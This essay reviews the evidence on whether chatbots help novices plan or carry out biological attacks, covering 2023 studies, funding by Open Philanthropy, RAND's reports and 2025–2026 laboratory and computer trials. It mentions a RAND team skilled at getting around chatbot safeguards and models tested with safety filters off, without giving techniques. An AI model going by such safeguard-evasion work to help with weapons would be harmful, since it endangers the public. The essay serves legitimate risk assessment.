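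A co-author of the second paper replied under the essay, speaking only for themselves. They agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the paper does not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. But they stood by the claim about future models, arguing that language models are useful as cheap experts who can explain, tutor and troubleshoot, which a textbook can't do. The co-author asked whether confident sceptics would also bet that language models will have roughly no effect on drug research or general biology over the next three to ten years and, if not, what makes weapons research different.

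This is a good argument, and the essay has no complete answer to it. 1a3orn had suggested that open models might speed up cures for cancer, and it is awkward to expect that much help with medicine and none with harm. 1a3orn replied that the same reasoning would have condemned Google, which also made scattered information easier to find and use. 1a3orn also argued that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology may be nearly as useful to an attacker as one willing to discuss weapons. If so, the proposed restrictions would miss most of the danger, since closed models answer innocent-sounding laboratory questions too.

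If the real claim was about future models, though, it's less clear what the experiment was for. The co-author partly accepted this, saying that the team could perhaps have made the same case without a hackathon. But he added that the point about non-experts is often less clear to policy audiences when experts merely assert it. So part of the experiment's purpose was to persuade, which partly supports the critic's charge of advocacy. Jeff Kaufman, a colleague at SecureBio, had already written in *Public Weights?* (2023) that he liked several things about the paper but thought it lacked a settled message.

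### Where the footnotes led

Most policymakers never read either study. They were more likely to come across a policy paper such as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which has more than 20 authors and was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The paper argues that some highly capable models should not be released openly, at least at first, and biological weapons are among its main examples of extreme risk. 1a3orn followed all of its citations on biology and sorted them into background material, statements from AI companies, and science.

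The background material was mostly irrelevant. It included two papers on AI systems for chemistry, and one of those systems relied on 17 tools that human experts had built for it. It also included a chair's statement from a meeting held by Helena Biosecurity, and that statement cited mainly government documents.

The company statements were more relevant, and 1a3orn considered Anthropic's the best evidence in the set. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone. It judged the effect likely small at the time but possibly serious within two to three years. The MIT studies lacked this comparison, but Anthropic published only its conclusions and no data, so readers couldn't know whether the experts had spent a comparable time searching the internet,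 or what "small" meant. Testimony to Congress by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also cited but added nothing that outsiders could check.

That left two scientific papers, the classroom exercise and Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an overview that separates the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Sandbrink argued that language models might mainly widen access to existing capabilities, while design tools might make the worst possible attack worse. He thought AI assistants might help with the parts of tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down) that can be put into words, such as undocumented tweaks to a method, but would largely be unable to teach muscle memory. He reported no experiment, called the risks "still largely speculative", and asked for careful studies comparing AI with the internet.

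Sandbrink's overview and the Helena statement both in turn cited the classroom exercise. A reader of the policy paper would therefore see several sources that seemed to agree, although all their experimental evidence came from a single one-hour classroom exercise. Each citation may have been reasonable on its own. In a later version of the overview, Sandbrink pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group searching the internet, a caveat that was more important to include in the policy papers.

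The policy papers overstated their evidence more in some claims than in others. Seger and colleagues cited Sandbrink's speculative overview for the statement that capable models *could* make it easier for non-experts to get known biological weapons, and such an overview can support a claim about what could happen. They had less support for saying that Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 2 found significant potential for biosecurity risk, because the company had called the present effect likely small. The worst case that 1a3orn quotes comes from a document by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It cites the classroom exercise for the claim that systems like ChatGPT can give step-by-step instructions for creating the deadliest pathogens. But Soice and colleagues had written that the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to walk them through a protocol.

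Several commenters thought 1a3orn had misread the policy paper, which discusses future models and doesn't call for a ban on existing ones. They pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues decline to predict how risky the next generation will be. 1a3orn admitted having paid too little attention to the distinction between existing and future models, but replied, correctly, that the paper is inconsistent about it. Elsewhere, Seger and colleagues advise readers to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to bring about specific extreme risks. Despite the footnote, policymakers who followed that advice would act soon.

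1a3orn's case for treating this one paper as typical of the field was also weak. 1a3orn wrote that many AI policy people had praised the paper, but the four people linked in the essay were its co-authors. One of them replied that none of the four had praised the paper in those terms, but agreed that the essay made valid criticisms of the biological literature the paper cites and of how strongly the paper put its case.

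### The grants

1a3orn then listed what Open Philanthropy had given to the people and organisations in this chain of citations:

| Recipient | Link to the citations | Amount listed |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the classroom exercise | At least $4 million |
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the classroom exercise | About $1.4 million |
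| Helena | Its biosecurity project issued the chair's statement | $0.5 million |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Wrote the overview | $77,000 |

The essay puts the total at tens of millions of dollars at least, but the listed sums come to about $11 million:

$5m + $4m + $1.4m + $0.5m + $0.08m ≈ $11m

The first two figures are minimums, so the true total may be higher. About $9 million of the $11 million went to two organisations that work on AI in general, and the list doesn't show how much of that paid for work related to biology.

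The essay also says that Open Philanthropy funded almost all the bad papers it examined. The list can't establish that, because a grant to an organisation isn't a grant for each paper its staff write. Only the second study says outright that Open Philanthropy funded it. Sandbrink disclosed that Open Philanthropy paid for his doctoral research. Soice and colleagues included no funding statement, which is a small failing given that two of them worked for a grantee.

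1a3orn offered two explanations. In the first, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models add to biological risk, the researchers left out the control group by oversight, and policy papers then misrepresented the results without anyone intending it. In the second, the funder "got what they paid for": studies just good enough to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie between the two.

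According to the co-author who replied, the team discussed a search-engine control before the hackathon and decided against it "for various reasons", which the co-author didn't specify. The innocent explanation therefore isn't quite right as stated, because the team chose to leave the control out. Cost or haste could explain that choice as well as bias could, and nothing in the reply suggests that the funder had a say in it.

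Someone who had worked for 18 months at another research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy disputed the second explanation. The employee had seen the funder ask for work on a specific topic only once, for a project on case studies of standards, and did not recall colleagues choosing a topic because the funder would like it. The employee guessed that the pattern had more to do with what interests people in AI safety. This account is useful evidence against the claim that the funder dictated topics, though it comes from one person at one organisation. It is weaker evidence on whether the funder shaped research by choosing whom to fund, because a funder that picks people who already share its interests does not need to tell them what to study.

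Another commenter, who thought the essay was correct and important, also blamed the community. People who worked on AI considered biology outside their field, so they accepted the headline results without reading the studies, and the commenter admitted to having done some of this. That explains the overstated citations better than money does, because a writer who trusts a colleague's summary will cite a weak study whether or not they share a funder. But Open Philanthropy had helped to build this community and paid many of the people in it, so it is hard to separate the effects of shared beliefs from those of shared funding, as with the Johns Hopkins center.

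The essay accuses the field of ignoring a sceptical paper, but Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute where the paper's author was based. As the commenter james smith pointed out, it had funded other research doubting that AI contributes much to biological risk. Open Philanthropy would have had little reason to fund this work if it wanted only alarming findings.

The criticism of the funder got less attention than the criticism of the evidence. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (freedomandutility, 2023), which shared 1a3orn's essay on the EA Forum, endorsed its claims about weak evidence and overconfident policy papers but did not mention Open Philanthropy. One reader objected that effective altruists should care most about the omitted part, since a funder that supervised research badly or commissioned propaganda would not deserve their support. Another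 was bothered more by the lack of a limitations section than by the missing control group, and would have forgiven a lot if the second paper had openly proposed a follow-up with controls. A third said that RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already writing up a controlled comparison.

### Evidence that researchers can't publish

A commenter who worked at SecureBio and disclosed funding from Open Philanthropy argued that the essay had overlooked information hazards, such as realistic ways a non-expert might succeed. Researchers who know of such examples can look overconfident to outsiders, because the published evidence is only part of what convinced them. The commenter acknowledged that researchers can still misunderstand a secret example, and that secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch.

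1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret information must be above reproach in everything they can make public. 1a3orn proposed that such organisations say in advance what evidence would change their minds and pay trusted opponents to work with them. The commenter replied that security laws often rest on secret intelligence, but liked the proposal.

Information hazards justify some of the gaps in the second paper. Gopal and colleagues blacked out the key information in their main figure and released chat logs only to people with a legitimate reason to see them. But secrecy doesn't explain the missing control group, because a team can publish how many checklist items each group found without naming them. According to the co-author, the redactions even made it easier to run a search-only group afterwards, because new participants couldn't look up the answers in the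 paper. The team was considering adding such a group in November 2023. Later trials, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, compared people using AI with people who had only the internet.

### The revised paper

Gopal and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 1 November 2023, about a week after the first. One complaint about the original was that the team had trained a model on public virology papers and then faulted it for containing virology knowledge. According to 1a3orn, the revision states that this training made essentially no difference, and that the model behaved much like one that had its safeguards removed but no virology training. 1a3orn objected that the paper contains no experiment comparing the two models, and accused the team of editing the paper to escape a criticism.

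The critic is right that a claim about how two models compare needs a test, or at least a description of the informal checks behind it. The team may well have made such checks, since its members tried out models before the hackathon, but readers had to take the result on trust. 1a3orn also noticed that the new claim helps the other side. If training on virology papers adds so little to a model's knowledge, a developer could leave virology out from the start and release the model with less fear that someone will add the knowledge later. That inference is a stretch, because the extra training cost about $20 and a determined group could spend far more.

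Other changes look more like ordinary correction. Before the revision, a different co-author had told a critic online that the paper's central claim was never that current open models beat search engines. The co-author thought they probably did, but was quite uncertain, and promised to make the distinction between current and future models clearer. The abstract did change in that direction, though the policy conclusion stayed the same. In the first version, the question was whether releasing weights would help "future malicious actors". In an abstract quoted on freedomandutility's page a week after the revision, it was whether releasing weights would help malicious actors use "more capable future models".

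Readers also disagreed about that conclusion. Several pointed out that Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and mandatory insurance, not a ban on open models. Developers who released weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for catastrophic damage above a set threshold and would have to carry insurance against it. If testing showed that a model was safe, the insurance would be cheap. 1a3orn thought this would amount to a ban, and that a similar rule in 1995 would have wiped out nearly all open-source software. The effect would depend largely on how insurers priced a risk that nobody had measured, and the study gave them no way to measure it.

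### Applying the four tests

The general fear of amateurs came before the money, but it is uncertain whether this group's concern did. Esvelt had published a paper in 2022 whose subtitle, as Gopal and colleagues cite it, includes the phrase "a future in which thousands can release new pandemics", so he plainly held the view before he tested chatbots. The essay lists grant amounts without dates, so we can't tell from it whether he held the view before Open Philanthropy's support began.

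Funders with other interests also asked the same question in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their own models for dangerous biological abilities. Their tests are only partly independent support, because both companies kept the weights of their leading models private, so warnings about open models did them little harm and might hamper competitors.

Neither study produced a result that would have disappointed a funder worried about catastrophe. 1a3orn went too far in arguing that the research could never have found open models to be safe. Both studies would have been reassuring if the chatbots had talked nonsense or the altered Llama had been useless. But they could not have shown that a chatbot answered well yet offered nothing beyond a search engine, the main alternative in 2023. Still, people inside the funded organisations publicly criticised the second paper. Kaufman wrote that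 nobody had reviewed his post beforehand or asked him either to write it or not to.

There's no sign that anyone's claims grew stronger after a grant. The claims known to have changed did so after criticism, and mostly became more careful about what current models could do. The weak design and overstated citations are well documented, but the evidence that the funder directed the work is little more than a list of grants. Selection explains the episode better. Open Philanthropy supported people who were already alarmed, and they ran quick demonstrations of what they expected to find. The funder's clearest failing was paying for the second study without requiring a comparison with the internet, which it could easily have afforded.

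## RAND's reports on AI and biological attacks, 2023–2025

In January 2024, researchers at the American think tank RAND reported that teams with a chatbot had planned biological attacks no better than teams with only the internet, a comparison the 2023 chatbot studies had left out. Seventeen months later, two other authors writing for RAND argued that chatbots already increased the risk of biological weapons. Open Philanthropy gave RAND tens of millions of dollars over the same years, so RAND is a good case for checking whether funding influenced a large grantee's claims.

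### The gifts

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy says another $14 million went to biosecurity research and to training biosecurity specialists. A grant database lists about $17 million for biosecurity policy in May 2023, but the funder's own figure is probably better. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million more. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies among the uses.

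In 2024 Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million for training and research, and in August of that year Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. A further $5 million for several initiatives appears in Open Philanthropy's list of grants. RAND received $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records $10 million in September 2025 for Canary, RAND's effort to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Together these come to:

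$5.5m + $14m + $10.5m + $2.5m + $6m + $5m + $2.5m + $10m = $56m

Only a quarter of that was expressly for biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend every gift except the one for Canary. His earlier work on technology and security had impressed Open Philanthropy's staff.

That makes it hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy paid for any particular report. The funding statement in the January 2024 study credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". That description fits Open Philanthropy's gifts, but it would also fit any other donor's. RAND's web page for the 2025 paper lists no funder.

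Matheny, who controlled the gifts, also encouraged this work. The 2024 researchers thanked him for emphasising the importance of RAND's research on AI and biological risks. In autumn 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had a say in choosing the company's directors.

Some RAND staff worried that, after taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with the Politico reporter who covered the dispute. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee later complained about RAND's role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but attributed that role to RAND's ties to large technology companies and to the administration. These complaints about RAND's influence on policy are not evidence that a donor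 changed a research finding.

### The interim report

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published their first report in October 2023, before they had results to compare. They wanted to know whether language models could help a group without state backing plan a large biological attack. According to RAND's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the models did not give explicit instructions for making a weapon but did offer guidance that could help someone plan an attack. The researchers left the practical effect of that guidance for later work.

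When RAND's researchers introduced these findings, they warned that attacks that once failed for lack of information might succeed with AI. At that point they had only examples of what the models wrote. Three months later, after reviewing all the conversations, they concluded that the worrying answers generally mirrored information already online.

One merit of the early report is that it publicly described the experiment's design before the results were in, which made it harder for anyone to change the design afterwards to get a preferred answer.

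### Seven weeks of planning

For the full study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) set up 12 main teams of three researchers each. They wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write an attack plan, compared with one hour in the MIT classroom exercise.

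Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and scored again. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), because an attack needs both sound biology and a workable operation. This method penalises lopsided plans, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with two 3s gets 3.0.

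| Main teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Chatbot A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Chatbot B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either chatbot (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

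### What so few teams can rule out

A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to see one. The published scores allow a rough calculation of which effects remain plausible, using a 95% confidence interval:

−0.22 ± 1.02 ≈ −1.2 to +0.8

So the chatbots may have made plans more than a point worse, or up to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would raise the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.3, on a scale where "satisfactory" starts at 7. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of summer 2023 did not turn bad plans into good ones, but only weak evidence against modest help. Nobody knows how much a one-point change on this scale would affect the odds of a real attack.

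Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and wrote that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That slightly overstates the study's sensitivity, because chance differences between teams would have hidden a true one-point increase from chatbots about half the time. They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger, though their own figures suggest closer to sixteen times.

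The make-up of the teams seems to have mattered more than the chatbots. Partway through the study, the researchers added a team of people skilled at getting around chatbot safeguards. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, but this was due mainly to its members' careful reading of the scientific literature. The score also makes the team look better than it should, because its plan skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar deduction would have put it below the best of the main teams, which scored 5.11.

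Two further teams had little knowledge of biology or chatbots. They were the study's closest match to the novices at the centre of the wider debate, and they finished last and third from last. Both had a chatbot, and no novice team had only the internet, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots helped them. Its null result applies to teams that were meant to include someone with biology experience.

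Chatbot A refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google, so its result may reflect its safeguards more than its knowledge. The researchers did not test models without safeguards. They also barred all teams from using printed books, which could have favoured the teams with a chatbot, because a chatbot trained on textbooks could have partly made up for the loss. Those teams still did no better than the others.

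The researchers correctly wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they also wrote that planning an attack lay beyond the abilities of existing models, which a comparison with the internet cannot establish. RAND's publicity made a stronger claim. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the findings of a study that covered only planning.

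Walsh also asked who should pay for such tests. A company that funds a study of its own model has an obvious conflict of interest, while a non-profit may not get access to unreleased models. RAND also depended on AI companies, which arranged secure access to the chatbots, and the null result suited those companies better than it did a donor worried about catastrophe.

### Brent and McKelvey on tacit knowledge

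In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that safety assessments had underestimated the danger. They thought AI companies were too reassured by the belief that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and relied on test questions that missed how AI could help both beginners and skilled people. RAND published the final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, on 31 December 2025 in a series for perspectives on policy issues.

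They first break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as obtaining materials or solving problems as they arise. They argue that a person can put the guidance for each ability into words, so a language model can supply it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic account by a writer at the University of Virginia, explains that by their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it.

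Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from the internet, and worked through a long series of practical problems. They judged his chemistry more complex than ordinary laboratory work with animal viruses. They also questioned three 2024 models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus.

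Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can do difficult technical work, but he did it without AI, which makes him an awkward example for a paper about AI. If a determined amateur can get that far with the internet, a chatbot may add less than the paper's title suggests. One success is also weak evidence of how often amateurs succeed, since those who give up rarely leave a detailed record.

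Like the 2023 studies, the paper has no search-only group and no laboratory work, so it argues for uplift without measuring it. It contradicts the 2024 study less directly than it may appear to, because Mouton and colleagues tested planning and left out laboratory work, where tacit knowledge should matter most.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, answers this kind of argument without naming the RAND paper. She objects to defining tacit knowledge as tips that people haven't written down yet. She argues that some skill is unconscious and passes between people only when they work side by side, and that some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Her main example is a Soviet plant that received samples and full protocols for an anthrax weapon but still needed five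 years and visits from the weapon's designers to produce it. She adds that novices cannot tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong.

Her evidence is stronger than Breivik's case in that it concerns actual biological weapons. But the Soviet plant was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale. Someone hoping to start an outbreak with a contagious virus might need far less, and the Soviet staff had no AI to consult when something went wrong. The underlying disagreement is about how much of the necessary skill can be put into words, and historical cases alone won't settle it. The mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices tested this more directly.

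### Why the conclusions changed

Different people wrote the 2024 and 2025 papers, and none of them is known to have changed position. McKelvey, who worked on the 2025 paper, had already co-written *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a comment in *Nature* that urged governments to act faster on the dangers. Guest, who worked on the 2024 paper, later worked on *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI agents could manage first steps with biological design tools and called for more testing.

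Better models are an obvious explanation, but they cannot be the whole one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes substantial advances after May 2024 on tests of expertise in biological weapons. OpenAI, which by then did not need grants, also grew more worried. It had reported at most a mild uplift from GPT-4 in early 2024, and by April 2025 considered its models close to its own "high risk" level. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published in December 2024, concluded that public chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. Although the review had to rely mostly on tests of older models, all three of the models Brent and McKelvey assessed were already available when it was published.

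The method changed as well, and here RAND's interim report is unexpectedly useful:

| | Models from 2023 | Models from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what the models wrote | Worrying (interim report) | Worrying (Brent and McKelvey) |
| Comparing plans made with and without a model | No significant difference (Mouton and colleagues) | Not repeated by RAND |

Researchers who judged only the chatbots' answers were concerned about both generations of models. The concern faded only when researchers compared the plans with what people could do without a chatbot. A good part of the change between 2024 and 2025 therefore probably comes from the method, but better models could explain the rest, because RAND did not make that comparison for the newer models.

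The closest study to a repeat of RAND's is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). People with a little scientific training planned attacks of several kinds, with a model or with only public tools, and experts scored the plans without knowing which had been made with a model. The researchers confirmed a material uplift for radiological attacks but not for biological ones. This is some evidence against the idea that newer models would have overturned RAND's result. However, the participants, scoring and model all differed from RAND's, and Amazon was testing its own product before release.

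The timing gives little support to the suspicion that RAND moved toward its funder's views. Open Philanthropy had given RAND at least $16 million by the end of October 2023, and RAND published the null result three months later. The unwelcome finding did not end the relationship, since the funder gave at least $18.5 million more between August 2024 and September 2025. Brent and McKelvey also went further than the funder's public position. They argued that existing models could already guide a motivated user, whereas Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2026 request for proposals that AI "could lower barriers" to biological weapons.

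A selection effect in hiring is harder to dismiss, because a president with $14 million for biosecurity can hire people who already take the threat seriously. RAND has kept working on the subject, and in August 2026 it proposed nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, including controls on biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

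Some evidence that could distinguish these explanations is public. The June abstract of Brent and McKelvey's paper warned that it might already be too late for better tests to help, and the December summary softened this by dropping the warning. The central claim stayed, although the $10 million gift for Canary arrived between the two versions. Reviewers' comments, earlier drafts and letters between RAND and Open Philanthropy would reveal much more, but none of these appears to be public. RAND could also disclose which gifts paid for which report, and repeat its 2024 experiment on newer models with novice teams in both groups.

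## Trials with novices in the laboratory and at the computer

In summer 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory near Boston. About half had chatbots as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The 2023 chatbot studies had not made this comparison, and RAND's 2024 study had made it only for written plans. The funders were worried about AI and biology, but they paid for a trial that could easily show chatbots making no difference, so they were not funding only research that would support their worries. The trial found roughly no difference, and the team published the result in February 2026.

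### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. About half studied biology or a related field, so many knew some of the theory. Participants worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials. Three "core" tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals and taught safety, but participants had to work out the methods themselves.

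The chatbots were the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with their safety filters off. Some of RAND's teams had gone back to Google searches after chatbots refused their requests, so turning the filters off removed one obvious explanation for a poor result.

An independent statistician assigned participants to groups at random, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used a chatbot. Before the trial, the team registered its main measure of success, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. After the eight weeks, it lowered the pass mark for one task because the original was unrealistic with the quantities supplied. The team still didn't know who was in which group, so it couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either.

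According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. The p-value was 0.76, nowhere near significance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* breaks the figures down by task:

| Task | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
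| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The chatbot group did better at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell growing came closest to significance, and the chatbot group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the chatbot group succeeded at cell growing, compared with 63% of the other group (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so the lowest p-value is weaker evidence than it appears.

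The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of them. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the fourth, so an early lead shows up again at later steps. Chatbots probably helped people get started and get further, without helping many more of them finish.

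### What nine successes can show

The team had expected many more successes. Based on pilot simulations, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. A trial with 75 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size. This chance, called the trial's power, drops quickly when successes are rare.

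Suppose chatbots really doubled a novice's odds of success, where odds are successes divided by failures. In the internet group, five people succeeded and 71 failed:

5 ÷ 71 = 0.07

Doubled odds mean ten successes for every 71 failures:

10 ÷ 71 = 0.14

10 ÷ 81 = 12.3%

If chatbots doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in a group of 77 would be expected to succeed. But with five successes in the internet group, the chatbot group needed 13 to reach significance on the test the team used, so the trial would usually have missed a real doubling. The researchers estimated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

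Because so few people finished, the researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and personal ability. They estimated that a novice with chatbots is 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could complete a task with the internet, an estimated 14% could do so with chatbots, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. The researchers labelled this analysis post hoc, meaning that they devised it after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. However, the main result alone gives little information about modest effects.

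For the core tasks together, the same model gives an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The planners were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial can't quite rule out the roughly twofold relative gain they expected from chatbots (40.4 ÷ 18.8 = 2.1), since it falls within that interval.

Both sides can therefore cite the study. Sceptics can point to a large, blinded trial whose registered main outcome showed no benefit, while people who are more worried can point to the gains at individual steps and the upper limit of 2.6. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites the trial for both its null result and its hint of some uplift. Both uses are legitimate, but it would be a mistake to treat the null result as proof that chatbots don't help, or the estimate of 1.4 as an established benefit.

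Forecasts made before the results came out show how far the trial departed from expectations. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts:

| | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
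| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virology experts made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated novices in general. They expected chatbots to raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters expected them to double it. Belief that chatbots help novices therefore extended beyond biosecurity specialists, the people most likely to depend on these funders.

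The result changed the forecasts slightly. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters gave a new estimate of the chance of a disastrous human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems reasonable, since the trial tested one part of the risk and could have missed a real effect.

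### The same generation of chatbots at the computer

At the computer, novices with much the same chatbots did far better than novices without them. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no science background and answered mostly written questions, alternating between using chatbots and using the internet alone. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, and they worked on long computer-based problems, usually one each.

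The headline finding was that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate. That number is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of scores. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%:

17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

That is still a large gain, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, the value for no effect. On one virology test, the novices with chatbots scored 28%, the novices with only the internet scored 5%, and experts with the internet but no chatbot scored 22%.

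The chatbots working alone often did better than the novices using them. A novice can gain much on a written test by passing on the chatbot's answer, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry out the work, spot what has gone wrong and try again. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right.

The internet-only group outscored the chatbot group on only one of the eight task sets, a long virology task, by 58% to 53%. The researchers had given both groups the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the chatbots' advantage, which would mean that part of the uplift on the other task sets came from finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to help.

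Zhang and colleagues went further than their evidence when they suggested that chatbots may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. Nobody in their study did laboratory work, and they called chatbots' effect on laboratory work an urgent open question. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude more cautiously that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. They also warn against comparing the sizes of effects across such different studies.

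The paper's acknowledgements name no outside funder, but SecureBio depends on grants from funders worried about biological risk. This more alarming result therefore came partly from the kind of organisation that critics distrust. However, the study had an internet-only group, so a finding of no uplift was possible.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Predictions about the effect of better models depend partly on what held back the novices in the laboratory. Smarter chatbots may not help much if the novices lacked manual skill, but if the problem was bad advice from the chatbots, it may already be disappearing.

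*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records. It concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that people can do entirely at the computer. The original team had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if most had known what to do and then failed at the lab work.

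The notebooks told against this. Many participants had asked for several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 people were in a position to succeed in their last attempt:

12 ÷ 56 = 21%

12 ÷ 29 = 41%

The success rate in the laboratory may therefore have been about twice what the original count implied. The rate for a typical novice could be lower, because people who chose well may have been more able in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect future trials could show more uplift.

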